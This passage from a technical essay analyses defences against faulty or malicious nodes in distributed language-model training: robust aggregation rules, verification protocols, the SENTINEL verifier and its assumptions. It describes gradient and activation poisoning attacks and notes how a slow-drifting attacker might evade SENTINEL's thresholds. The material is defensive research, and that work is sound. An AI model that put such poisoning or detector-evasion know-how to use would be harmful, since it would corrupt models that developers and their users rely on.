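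Without that sum, owners could select different replicas. Suppose a fault corrupts one replica's gradient in a single slice. The owner of that slice would reject the replica, but the other owners would see nothing unusual and might pick it. The result would combine slices from many replicas. The upper bound that Bareilles and colleagues prove for Krum's robustness coefficient would still hold, because squared errors and variances both add up over slices. But slice-by-slice Krum no longer discards a replica's whole gradient when one slice is found to be corrupted.

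Krum must also wait for the full distances, which requires extra memory or communication. *NEURON-Fabric* (2026), a study of low-precision gradient communication, notes that PyTorch, a widely used training framework, groups gradients into buckets so that it can send some of them while the backward pass is still computing the rest. The median can process each bucket as it arrives, but Krum cannot select a replica until the last bucket is in, so the GPUs must either keep all the slices in memory or transfer the selected replica's gradient afterwards.

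### How much data the rules throw away

Even when every replica is healthy, a robust rule usually produces a noisier gradient than averaging does. If the noise in each entry follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the average of *n* values has variance σ²/*n*, while the median has variance of about πσ²/(2*n*). The median of 128 gradients is about as precise as the average of 128 × 2/π ≈ 81, so the added noise is equivalent to losing the work of 47 replicas, or about 6,000 GPUs.

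| Rule, 128 replicas | Equivalent number of gradients averaged | GPUs' worth of work lost, of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 128 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, *t* = 1 | about 128 | about 50 |
| Trimmed mean, *t* = 12 | 121 | about 870 |
| Multi-Krum, *m* = 127 | about 127 | about 130 |
| Multi-Krum, *m* = 116 | about 116 | about 1,500 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81 | about 6,000 |
| Krum | 1 | about 16,300 |

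The geometric median should lose very little compared with plain averaging. In high dimensions, honest gradients all lie at about the same distance from their centre, so the geometric median gives them nearly equal weight.

Whether the lost precision slows training depends on how noisy the averaged gradient is to begin with. Let *g* be the true gradient, *s* the length of the noise in one replica's gradient and *m* the equivalent number of gradients averaged. For plain gradient descent on a loss with the same curvature *L* in every direction, a step of size γ lowers the loss on average by

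γ‖*g*‖² − ½*L*γ²(‖*g*‖² + *s*²/*m*).

With the best possible step size, this equals

(‖*g*‖²/2*L*) · 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *s*²/(*m*‖*g*‖²).

*r* is the ratio of the remaining noise to the gradient. If *r* is far below 1, the noise hardly matters. If it is far above 1, progress is nearly proportional to the number of gradients.

| *r* for the average of 128 | Progress per step with the median, relative to the average | With Krum |
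|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 8% |
| 1 | 78% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 66% | 0.9% |

At *r* = 1, the median needs about 29% more steps. A 54-day stretch on 16,384 GPUs would take 69 days and use six million more GPU-hours. Krum is impractical unless the batch is far larger than it needs to be. Developers have little reason to pay for such a batch, so *r* is probably not tiny in a well-planned run. It also rises late in training as the gradient shrinks. These figures are rough because they assume plain gradient descent, while real runs use AdamW or Muon.

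The coordinate-wise median is also biased when gradients are skewed. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines, each processing 8 images per step. The median failed to converge even with no attackers. Centred clipping's final accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below to 0.1 points above that of a plain all-reduce, depending on the clipping radius. A replica in a frontier run processes far more data per step, which should reduce the bias, but the rare-token problem suggests that some would remain.

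On efficiency alone, the median is a poor choice for a large run. Multi-Krum and a lightly trimmed mean lose about 1% of the data or less when they allow for one bad replica, which is the realistic case for worn-out chips.

### What if the aggregating chip is bad?

The theorems for these rules assume that a reliable server aggregates the gradients. With sharding, every GPU aggregates a slice, including the faulty ones, and a GPU that returns wrong numbers for its slice bypasses the rule. With the median, that GPU can corrupt the update to only 25 million of the 405 billion parameters, but by any amount. Krum is more vulnerable because the GPUs add up their partial distances with an ordinary sum. One GPU could make Krum select replica 7 by adding a huge number to the distance between every pair of replicas that doesn't include replica 7, and that replica's gradient would then update the entire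 model.

Early systems mostly did not protect against a faulty aggregator. AGGREGATHOR, the 2019 system by Damaskinos and colleagues, protects against bad workers but assumes its central server is reliable. Garfield, a 2021 library, also supports several copies of the server, so that training can tolerate a minority of bad copies. Workers must then send their gradients to every copy, and Gorbunov and colleagues cite such redundant communication as one reason earlier methods are poorly suited to large models.

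Gorbunov and colleagues designed a protocol for volunteers who train a model together over the internet without trusting anyone in particular. They assume that fewer than half of the participants, called peers, are malicious and that everyone can read all the training data. One step works as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines, so anyone could compute the same gradient.
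2. It cuts the gradient into slices and publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each one. It then sends each slice to its owner, as in the sharded median. The hashes prevent it from changing its account later.
3. Each owner combines its slices with centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result back.
4. The peers jointly draw a random direction that no one could have predicted and use it to test the owners' results.
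5. A few randomly chosen peers act as validators. Each one recomputes another peer's gradient and compares the hashes, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.

The test in step 4 works because, if an owner repeats the centred clipping until the result *x* stops changing, the clipped differences between the submitted vectors and *x* add up to zero. In the seven-worker example with a radius of 0.5, *x* is 0.8. The honest values contribute −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two values of −10 contribute −0.5 each, so the sum is zero. If the owner returned 0.5 instead, the sum would be 1.1. For long vectors, each peer publishes a single number, the inner product of its own clipped difference with the random direction, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero. An owner who altered the result before learning the direction has almost no chance of passing, unless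 colluding peers publish false numbers to make up the difference.

When a validator accuses a peer, all the others recompute the disputed gradient and ban whichever of the two was wrong. A peer can also remove another for a different protocol violation, such as refusing to send data, but it must then leave the run too. Malicious peers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them removes an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, which is a slightly smaller share.

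The checks add very little traffic, on the order of *n*² numbers per peer, or about 16,000 for 128 peers. A validator does no training, so using one among 128 replicas would reduce training compute by 0.8%. Each replica would be checked about once every 128 steps, or 13 minutes at Llama 3's pace. A chip that makes an error in one step out of a hundred would run for about 22 hours, on average, before a check coincided with an error. The comparison works only if the validator's hardware reproduces the gradient bit for bit.

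In their CIFAR-10 tests, 7 of the 16 peers were malicious. One validator was enough against every attack except the small shifts devised by Baruch and colleagues, which required two. The other defences, including the geometric median and centred clipping with a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks.

Gorbunov and colleagues then pre-trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines with one GPU each. They used one validator, and seven machines turned malicious at step 1,000 or step 5,000. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model returned to its earlier loss much faster than it had first reached it. Without attacks, the final loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary training. They tried flipped signs, flipped labels and large vectors in a random direction, but not the small shifts or inner-product manipulation, which would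 have required the attackers to run an extra all-reduce at every step.

The paper's largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators. The protocol banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150. The test covered two attacks, with one run each. In the 16-machine setup, clipping took under 3% of the step time on a CPU, or under 4% during an attack, and would take even less on a GPU. The model had less than 1/20,000 as many parameters as Llama 3 405B, which limits the weight of this evidence, but the experiment is unusual in letting nearly half of the participants attack both the gradients and the aggregation.

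### The largest runs with outside contributors

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on hardware owned by strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that scores how useful each contributor's updates are and pays contributors in tokens accordingly. A run that anyone could join used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

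*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 contributors took part in total, with at most 20 in any round. Each supplied at least eight GPUs, trained alone for 30 steps and then uploaded the change in its parameters. In each round, a validator checked a sample of contributors by applying each update individually and measuring how much the loss fell on small batches. It also kept a running ranking. To catch copying, it compared the improvement on the contributor's assigned data with the improvement on other data, and gave a negative score to any update that helped more on the other data.

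The run then scaled the selected updates relative to their median length and averaged them. With 17 contributors, the average number per round, one bad update could shift the result by only about 6% of a typical update. This is a mild robust rule, closer to clipping than to Krum. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues show that a large model can train well under this scheme, but an ordinary run with paid volunteers gives little evidence of how the scheme would fare against a determined attacker.

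They also avoided relying on an untrusted aggregator. Compression shrank each update more than 146-fold, from 288 GB to about 2 GB, so every contributor could download all the selected updates and compute the average itself. Contributors still had to trust the validator's selection. At the same compression, 128 Llama 3 gradients would shrink from 207 TB to 1.4 TB. Each GPU could receive the other replicas' versions of its entire share of the gradient in about 11 GB, less than it sends in the first half of a ring all-reduce, and every replica could then run the robust rule itself. This is speculative, because the compression worked on updates that summarised 30 steps, not on single-step gradients.

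Compression also rules out the median. Each contributor sent only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096 and set the rest to zero. The median of an entry would be zero unless more than half of the contributors had sent it, so most of the model's parameters would barely change. Rules based on the length of the whole vector avoid this problem.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with far more participants but less protection. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The nodes periodically averaged their weights in slices, much like the sharded scheme above, but only nodes belonging to the operator, Pluralis Research, could own a slice. The stated reason is reliability, since an owner that dropped out mid-round would leave its slice unaveraged. Pluralis also verified the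 software of anyone who joined, and nodes shut themselves down if their gradients contained invalid values. The averaging was an ordinary weighted mean, which does not limit the influence of a contributor that sends plausible but wrong weights.

Other groups have trained models over the internet by accepting only approved contributors, as with INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion).

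| Run | Parameters | Participants | Protection against bad values | Who aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-large (Gorbunov and colleagues) | about 18 million | 64, of which 31 attacked | Centred clipping, recomputed gradients, bans | Every peer, with checks |
| Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion | Up to 20 per round | Scoring, scaling to the median length | Every contributor, from public files |
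| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributor nodes | Verified software, invalid-value checks | The operator's nodes |
| Llama 3 405B, main stage (Meta) | 405 billion | 128 replicas in one company's cluster | No robust rule | The GPUs, by summing |

In open runs, one person can also register under many names and fake a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues propose counting a newcomer's gradients only after validators have approved a long series of them. An attacker's influence would then be roughly proportional to the computing power they control.

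Fine-tuning can avoid the bandwidth problem. In *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Egger, Bakshi and Bitar have workers estimate updates from measurements of the loss and send only a few numbers per round, so the server can easily apply a robust rule. These numbers carry much less information than a full gradient, so the method is unlikely to suit pre-training.

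### What large laboratories do instead

No frontier training run is publicly known to have used Krum, a median, a trimmed mean or any other robust rule in place of the sum. Laboratories have documented simpler measures, but they publish little about their training systems, so one of them may use a robust rule privately.

Gradient clipping is the most common of these rules. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, for example, reports capping the length of the gradient at 1.0. Developers normally apply this cap to the combined gradient, which is too late to stop a bad replica from dominating it. Suppose 127 replicas send the same gradient of length 1 and one sends a vector 1,000 times as long at right angles to it. The average has a length of about 7.9. After it is clipped to length 1, its component is 0.99 in the bad direction and only 0.13 in the correct one. If each replica clipped its own gradient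 before averaging, the component in the bad direction would be less than 0.01.

Clipping before the sum also adds the least overhead of any robust measure for a frontier run. Each replica needs only the length of its own gradient, which its 128 GPUs can compute by summing one number from each. The ordinary all-reduce then works as before, including reduction in the network, and no data is discarded. The main drawback is that a replica needs this length before it sends its first bucket, so it would have to delay communication or rely on an estimate from earlier steps. Because each replica clips its own gradient, the method guards against faults but not against a chip designed to skip the clipping.

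Skipping steps is another common safeguard. The open training code from the Allen Institute for AI, for instance, includes an optimizer that discards an update if the loss or the gradient norm jumps far above its recent average. This stops the worst spikes but wastes the work of every healthy replica in that step. It does not catch the silent faults that made up most of ByteDance's incidents.

Laboratories find faulty chips by repeating computations. Google's report on its first Gemini models describes replaying computations to isolate bad hardware, alongside scans of idle machines. ByteDance's AEGIS also relies on recomputation. Wang proposes giving several replicas the same input and taking a majority vote on compact signatures of their results. Healthy replicas agree exactly, so even a small error stands out. Comparing signatures also means the software never has to gather whole gradients.

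Recomputation suits a company that owns its cluster better than a robust rule does. A rule such as Krum can exclude a bad gradient from a training step, but the faulty chip stays in service until the operator finds and replaces it.

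## Do they work with tensor and pipeline parallelism?

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean still work when each replica is split over many chips, but they can only compare whole replicas, because one bad chip can corrupt the gradients of other chips in the same replica. The chips within a replica all do different work, so they produce no duplicate results to compare.

### One wrong value, step by step

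A replica of four chips can show how the damage spreads. Chips A and B split the first layer by tensor parallelism, and chips C and D split the second layer, which is the next pipeline stage. Each chip holds one weight: 2 for A, 3 for B, and 0.5 each for C and D. The input is 1 and the target output is 4.

On the forward pass, A computes 2 × 1 = 2 and B computes 3 × 1 = 3. They pass the sum, 5, to the second stage. C and D each compute 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the output is 5, which is 1 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope at the output is also 1. On the backward pass, C's and D's weights each get a gradient equal to the slope times the stage's input, 1 × 5 = 5. C and D each send back 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1, so A's and B's weights each get a gradient of 1 × 1 = 1.

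Suppose a bit flips in the exponent of A's partial result and the 2 becomes an 8. The first stage's sum and the output are both 11, so the slope is 7 instead of 1. C and D compute gradients of 7 × 11 = 77, and A and B compute 7. B, C and D made no arithmetic mistakes, but their gradients are 7 to 15 times too large.

The table also shows two other faults in the same replica. In one, C sends 2 instead of 0.5 on the backward pass. In the other, C computes only its own weight's gradient incorrectly.

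| Chip | Correct gradient | A's forward result is wrong | C's backward result is wrong | C's own gradient is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 77 | 5 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 77 | 5 | 5 |

The sequences in a language model's batch don't interact, so a single wrong activation corrupts only one sequence's contribution to the gradient. Each Llama 3 replica processed 16 sequences per step. Attention spreads the error from the affected token to later ones, and the backward pass spreads it to earlier ones. Each chip then sums its sequences' contributions, so the replica's gradient contains the error.

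*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of forward and backward errors on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. When some chips sent zeros forward instead of activations, the validation loss ended at 11.8 instead of 3.8. A model guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. When the same share of chips sent zeros backward, the loss ended at 3.9.

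No vote among the four chips could have caught A's mistake, because A and B hold different weights and should return different numbers. The layer needs the sum of those numbers, which is all the second stage receives. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, call this a lack of comparable values. In their example, a stage that receives a vector of zeros cannot check whether the previous stage really computed zeros.

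Comparing replicas still works. The damaged replica submits (7, 7, 77, 77), while healthy replicas, which process different text, submit vectors nearer to (1, 1, 5, 5). A robust rule can reject the outlier without locating the fault. When the fault is on the backward pass, the median and the trimmed mean also discard less correct data than Krum, because they treat each entry separately and can keep the correct values from C and D. In a pipeline of 16 stages, a backward fault at a random stage leaves the gradients of about half the stages correct.

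### How many replicas a few bad chips can taint

We can call a replica tainted if at least one of its chips returns wrong values in the current step. In the main Llama 3 layout, a replica is clean only if all 128 of its chips are. If a fraction *p* of chips is bad and they are spread at random, the probability that a replica is tainted is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁸.

| Bad chips, share of all | Bad chips of 16,384 | Probability that a replica is tainted | Average number tainted, of 128 |
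|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 8 | 6% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 12% | 15 |
| 0.54% | 88 | 50% | 64 |
| 1% | 164 | 72% | 93 |

The risk of losing the honest majority rises steeply with the share of faulty accelerators. At 0.3%, the chance that at least half the replicas are tainted is around one in 100,000. At 0.4% it is about one in 70, and at 0.5% nearly one in three.

Worn-out chips are unlikely to reach these levels. At ByteDance's incident rate, a run as long as Llama 3's would have about eight faulty GPUs (the first row of the table). Even if all eight made an error in the same step, they would corrupt about 8 replicas, and Krum tolerates 62.

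Placement matters as much as the number of bad chips. In the worst case, 64 bad chips are all in different replicas and taint 64 replicas, half of the total. If they are placed at random, they taint about 50, because some share a replica. If all 64 are in the same replica, they taint only that one. An operator who could pack bad chips together perfectly would keep an honest majority with up to 8,064 of them, or 49% of the cluster.

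Packing is useful mainly for suspected chips, such as those from a batch with many failures or from recently repaired servers, because an operator would remove any chips it knew were bad. Suppose 164 chips are bad and the operator suspects three quarters of them. The 123 suspected chips fit into one replica. The other 41 land at random and taint about 35 more, so about 36 replicas are tainted instead of the 93 expected without packing. If the suspicions are wrong, the operator loses little, since it was going to use those chips anyway.

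### Published layouts compared

The formula depends on the number of chips per replica, which varies widely. The table applies the formula and Krum's condition, *n* > 2*f* + 2, to the layouts compared earlier and two more that Wang collected.

| Configuration | Chips per replica | Replicas | Bad replicas Krum tolerates | Fewest bad chips that exceed this | Average replicas tainted if 0.1% of chips are bad |
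|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron 1T | 512 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B, long documents | 2,048 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7.0 |
| MegaScale-MoE | 120 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| GLM-130B | 32 | 24 | 10 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-MoE | 48 | 32 | 14 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 405B, main stage | 128 | 128 | 62 | 63 | 15 |
| MegaScale 175B | 64 | 192 | 94 | 95 | 12 |

The runs with six and eight replicas would be the hardest to protect. If 0.1% of chips were bad, both would have more tainted replicas than Krum tolerates. In the Megatron layout, two bad chips out of 3,072 would exceed Krum's limit if they were in different replicas. MegaScale 175B has the widest margin because it has many small replicas. Larger models generally need more chips per replica, so the margin narrows as the model grows on a cluster of fixed size.

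Two of the rows are for mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, which exchange tokens so that each token reaches its experts. A faulty expert chip therefore returns wrong outputs for tokens from every chip in its group. A fault in the router sends a token to the wrong expert, whose output will probably look ordinary.

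Mixture-of-experts models also make honest gradients harder to compare, because replicas read different text and the same expert may process many more tokens in one replica than in another. If an expert receives no tokens in more than half of the replicas at some step, the median of its gradient is zero, and it learns nothing from the replicas where it did receive tokens. This is the same problem as with rare tokens, but it affects a whole sub-network. It is most likely to affect specialised experts in runs where each replica processes little text per step.

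It is hard to know how the newest mixture-of-experts models compare. Wang notes that the developers of Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 describe some form of data parallelism but do not say how many replicas they used in pre-training.

### When one chip owns a slice of the model

All of this assumes that the corruption happens before aggregation. In many large runs, a chip can also corrupt the model after aggregation, because it alone holds and updates some of the parameters.

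Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. If every replica kept a full copy of these averages and the weights in 32-bit numbers, each Llama 3 GPU would need about 38 GB for its share of one replica, nearly half its memory. ZeRO, a method from Microsoft, avoids this duplication by splitting the optimizer's data across the replicas. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which Meta used for Llama 3, also splits the weights. Each GPU then stores about 0.3 GB of weights and averages for 25 million parameters.

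A GPU that updates its slice of the weights wrongly bypasses any robust rule. It sends the same wrong weights to all 128 replicas, so comparing their next gradients reveals nothing unusual. The formula for tainted replicas does not help either, because a single bad chip can taint all of them.

Some of these errors can persist for a long time. Suppose the GPU stores one parameter's average squared gradient as a thousand times its correct value. AdamW divides by the square root of this average, so the parameter's updates become about 32 times too small. The average is commonly set to decay by 0.1% per step, so recovery takes about 6,900 steps, or eleven and a half hours at Llama 3's training speed.

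Errors in the weight update are probably a minor concern for worn-out chips. Updating 25 million parameters takes roughly half a billion arithmetic operations, while a GPU does about 2.4 quadrillion in one step of Llama 3 training. If errors were equally likely in every operation, about one in five million would fall in the update. That share would be higher if the update relied heavily on a defective circuit, but the forward and backward passes would still do nearly all the arithmetic. For an attacker who deliberately modifies a chip, the update is a much more attractive target, because it gives direct control over some of the weights and no other chip repeats the calculation.

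Wang's system repeats a sample of optimizer updates and compares the results across chips, but it disables this check when each slice has a single owner, because there is no second copy to compare. One remedy would be to give each slice three owners. The chip that receives the combined gradient would pass it (99 MB for Llama 3) to two others, and all three would apply the update. Healthy chips should produce identical results, so a majority vote could resolve any mismatch. Each GPU would need about 0.6 GB of extra memory, less than 1% of its total. The vote would not catch errors in aggregation, because one chip would still combine the gradients for each slice.

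### Attacks on the traffic between stages

In open training runs, strangers may control individual pipeline stages and choose what to send to the next one. Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning language models of 345 million to 7 billion parameters, each split into a pipeline across several GPUs. In a fixed share of training iterations, the attacker took over a randomly chosen stage and either flipped the sign of the activations going forward or replaced the gradients going backward with random noise. The attacker could not take over the first or last stage, which hold the training text and the correct answers.

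The table shows the perplexity of some of the resulting models. Lower is better.

| Model and data | No attack | Flipped activations, 30% of iterations | 70% | Noise as gradients, 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, web text | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web text | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, scientific abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |

Attacks on 70% of iterations ruined these models. Attacks on 30% gave erratic results, and some attacked models did better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, which would make them a poor baseline. Both attack rates are far higher than any plausible hardware fault would produce, so the experiment is mainly evidence that a single pipeline has no protection of its own against a determined attacker.

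The defence has each stage hold a copy of the previous stage's layers, repeat that stage's calculation and report a mismatch if the results differ. A malicious stage could try to pass this check by reporting a false input along with the output that matches it. Each stage therefore also sends its output to the stage two ahead, which can check the reported input against it. When a stage reports a mismatch, a central server routes data around the two suspect stages. With activations flipped in half of the iterations, the defended OPT-350M reached a perplexity of 35 on web text, compared with 3,564 for the undefended model.

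The defended models also beat the clean ones, by up to a factor of three. Lu and colleagues think that skipping layers reduced overfitting, so this result probably would not carry over to a better-tuned run. The defence also needs the first stage, last stage and central server to be honest, and it repeats nearly all the computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating every worker's calculation halves training speed.

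Some systems for training over the internet have no fixed replicas. In SWARM, a widely cited design, each small batch goes to any available worker at the next stage. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, improve SWARM's routing and its recovery when workers crash. They do not defend against workers that send wrong values, and they note that random activations could stop such a system from converging.

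Flexible routing also undermines robust aggregation. Suppose each stage has eight workers, one of them bad, and each worker processes 16 small batches before they combine gradients. A healthy worker at the next stage has only a (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 12% chance of receiving none of the bad worker's output. Most healthy workers therefore submit slightly wrong gradients, and there may be no clean majority to compare them with.

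### SENTINEL

SENTINEL, which researchers at Pluralis Research developed, checks the traffic between stages without repeating any of the computation. Verifier nodes sit between consecutive stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them. The main steps are:

1. For the first 1,000 training steps or so, only honest workers take part. During this time, each verifier builds up a running average of the activations from its stage, and another of the gradients. At each step, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the mean across replicas (0.8 and 0.2 for gradients).
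2. The verifier then compares each worker's output with the running average. It uses four measures: the mean absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling, the share of entries whose sign differs, and an approximate distance between the two sets of values as distributions.
3. It flags the worker if any measure is too far from its recent median. The allowed distance is a multiple of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles over the last 100 steps.
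4. Five flags lead to a ban, and a deviation 100 times over the threshold leads to an immediate one. A worker with 100 clean steps in a row has one flag removed.

For example, if a measure's recent values have a median of 1.0 and quartiles of 0.8 and 1.2, and the multiple is 1.5, the verifier flags anything outside 0.4 to 1.6. It adjusts the multiple to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen target.

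An error at one stage makes workers at later stages look suspicious, so when a verifier flags a worker, it signals the other verifiers to ignore anomalies at later stages for that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the affected workers the running average of the gradient instead of the corrupted one, so training continues.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 8 replicas of 16 stages each, for 128 workers in all. Two of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. These are some of the final validation losses, with the share of malicious workers that the system banned:

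| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Malicious workers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.821 | 3.819 | – |
| Activations: zeros | 11.761 | 3.809 | 100% |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 7.675 | 3.841 | 100% |
| Activations: noise designed to look normal | 7.682 | 3.826 | 100% |
| Gradients: random values | 9.595 | 3.818 | 100% |
| Gradients: noise designed to look normal | 4.176 | 3.943 | 79% |
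| Gradients: every sign flipped | 3.893 | 3.893 | 0% |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 3.982 | 3.990 | 0% |

The system caught every attack that would have destroyed the model. It missed every gradient sign flip, probably because gradient entries are scattered on both sides of zero, so a flipped vector has about the same statistics as an uncorrupted one.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do limited harm. They prove that training still converges to a region whose size is proportional to the detection threshold. As with the guarantees for robust aggregation, the proof does not establish whether that region is small enough to be acceptable. In the worst undetected case in the table, the loss was 0.17 higher than without an attack, which corresponds to 19% higher perplexity. A developer paying for more compute to lower the loss would notice a gap of that size.

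The results are also weaker for larger models. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the system missed every worker that added random noise to its activations, although the noise did little harm. When workers sent old activations instead, the system banned them all, but five out of every eight bans were of honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning for this model and acknowledge that the false alarms need to be reduced.

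The largest test used a model with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers. SENTINEL banned 69% of the malicious workers, and the final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. The 176 workers were simulated on eight GPUs, and the run covered only about 490 million tokens, so it provides little evidence of how the system would behave over months. Another test was closer to a real deployment, with 128 workers on cloud machines using SWARM's routing. The attack disrupted training only when SENTINEL was not used.

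### Do its assumptions hold?

SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers are honest and work correctly. This is reasonable in an open run, since the organiser can operate them itself. SWARM already has nodes that route all the traffic between stages, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each of these nodes costs about $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker.

In a data centre, the extra traffic would be a bigger problem. At each boundary between Llama 3's stages, a replica sends about 4.3 GB of activations forward and the same amount of data backward at every step. Across 15 boundaries and 128 replicas, this comes to about 16 TB per step, all of which would have to go through the verifiers instead of directly between GPUs. A faulty verifier could also corrupt everything that passes through it.

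The system also needs honest workers for the first stage and the last two, because whoever runs them could change the training text or the correct answers. In the 16-stage model, the organiser has to provide 24 of the 128 workers. The organiser can do this in an open run, but when the concern is hardware faults, nobody can guarantee that a particular chip is sound. The verifiers would still check what these stages send to the others, but not whether the loss is correct.

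The third assumption is an honest majority at each stage. If a verifier flags more than half of the workers at a stage, it attributes the flags to a change in the data and clears them all. Attackers who control most of the workers at a stage can therefore avoid being caught.

An honest majority at each stage is much easier to achieve than an honest majority of replicas. In the 128-worker test, a replica contains no malicious workers only if it avoids them at all 13 attacked stages, which has a probability of (3/4)¹³, or about 2%. If all the malicious workers were active at once, they would corrupt almost every replica and robust aggregation across replicas would fail, even though at least six of the eight workers at every stage would be honest.

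Dolatabadi and colleagues also work out how many malicious workers the system can tolerate if it assigns them to stages at random. With *P* stages and *d* workers at each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers is at most

*dP*/2 − *P*√((*d*/2) ln(*P*/ε)).

For the main Llama 3 layout, we can treat the eight GPUs that share a stage as one worker. With *d* = 128, *P* = 16 and ε = 1%, the limit is 676 bad groups out of 2,048, or a third, if they are placed at random. If each contained one bad GPU, that would be 4% of the cluster, about ten times as many as the 64 well-placed GPUs that can defeat robust aggregation. An attacker who could choose positions would still need only 64 GPUs, all in different groups at the same stage.

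The formula gives no guarantee for the 128-worker test because eight workers per stage are too few. If a quarter of the workers were malicious and assigned to stages at random, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one of the 13 attacked stages would lose its honest majority. The experiment avoided this by placing exactly two malicious workers at each stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that malicious workers do not cooperate. In a separate test, the system still worked when up to 60% of them attacked at the same time, but beyond that it banned many more honest workers. The researchers tried one attack that used knowledge of the defence, in which workers imitated the running average while drifting in a chosen direction. The attack was strong enough to ruin an unprotected run, but SENTINEL caught all of the workers. A more patient attacker might do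 better, because the verifier sets each threshold using past deviations that it did not flag. A worker that increased its deviation slowly could therefore widen the limits over time.

### Combining verifiers with robust aggregation

SENTINEL does not check the gradients of a worker's own weights, so it misses the fault in the last column of the four-chip table. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest using a robust rule for those gradients. The two defences fit together well, because if the verifiers stop wrong activations at the stage boundary, an error can't spread through the whole replica. A robust rule could then compare the replicas one stage at a time, treating a group of 8 chips as a worker instead of all 128. With 1% of chips bad, about 8% of these groups would be bad, compared with 72% of whole replicas.

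This works only for errors that the verifiers catch, and there is little evidence for the combination. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced averaging with Krum and Bulyan in a run with three malicious workers out of eight per stage. The final losses were 3.873 and 3.883, compared with 3.827 for plain averaging under the same kind of attack. But the attackers corrupted only the traffic between stages, not the weight gradients that Krum and Bulyan compare. The test therefore measured how much the robust rules degraded training, not how much protection they added. Three malicious workers out of eight is also more than either rule's guarantee covers.

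SENTINEL is also poorly suited to most of the hardware faults that ByteDance and others have recorded. Its four measures are averages over a whole vector of activations, and at each Llama 3 stage boundary that vector has about two billion entries per replica. If a faulty chip changed ten of them by ordinary amounts, the averages would hardly move. Very large errors would change the averages noticeably, but capping each replica's gradient already limits those errors with much less overhead.

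## How can computation inside a replica be checked?

Robust rules compare gradients with one another because nobody knows the correct gradient in advance. The arithmetic behind a gradient is easier to check because a matrix multiplication has one right answer, so even a slight error is provable when the replica's gradient looks ordinary. Checks on the arithmetic can catch small errors that Krum or the median miss, and can identify the faulty chip as well as the replica.

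### Checksums for matrix products

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, to get *C*. Adding up each row of *C* is the same as multiplying *C* by a column of ones, written **1**. Since *C* should equal *AB*, two routes must lead to the same row sums:

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

The left side sums each row of the computed product *C*. The right side sums each row of *B* and multiplies *A* by the resulting vector, without using *C*.

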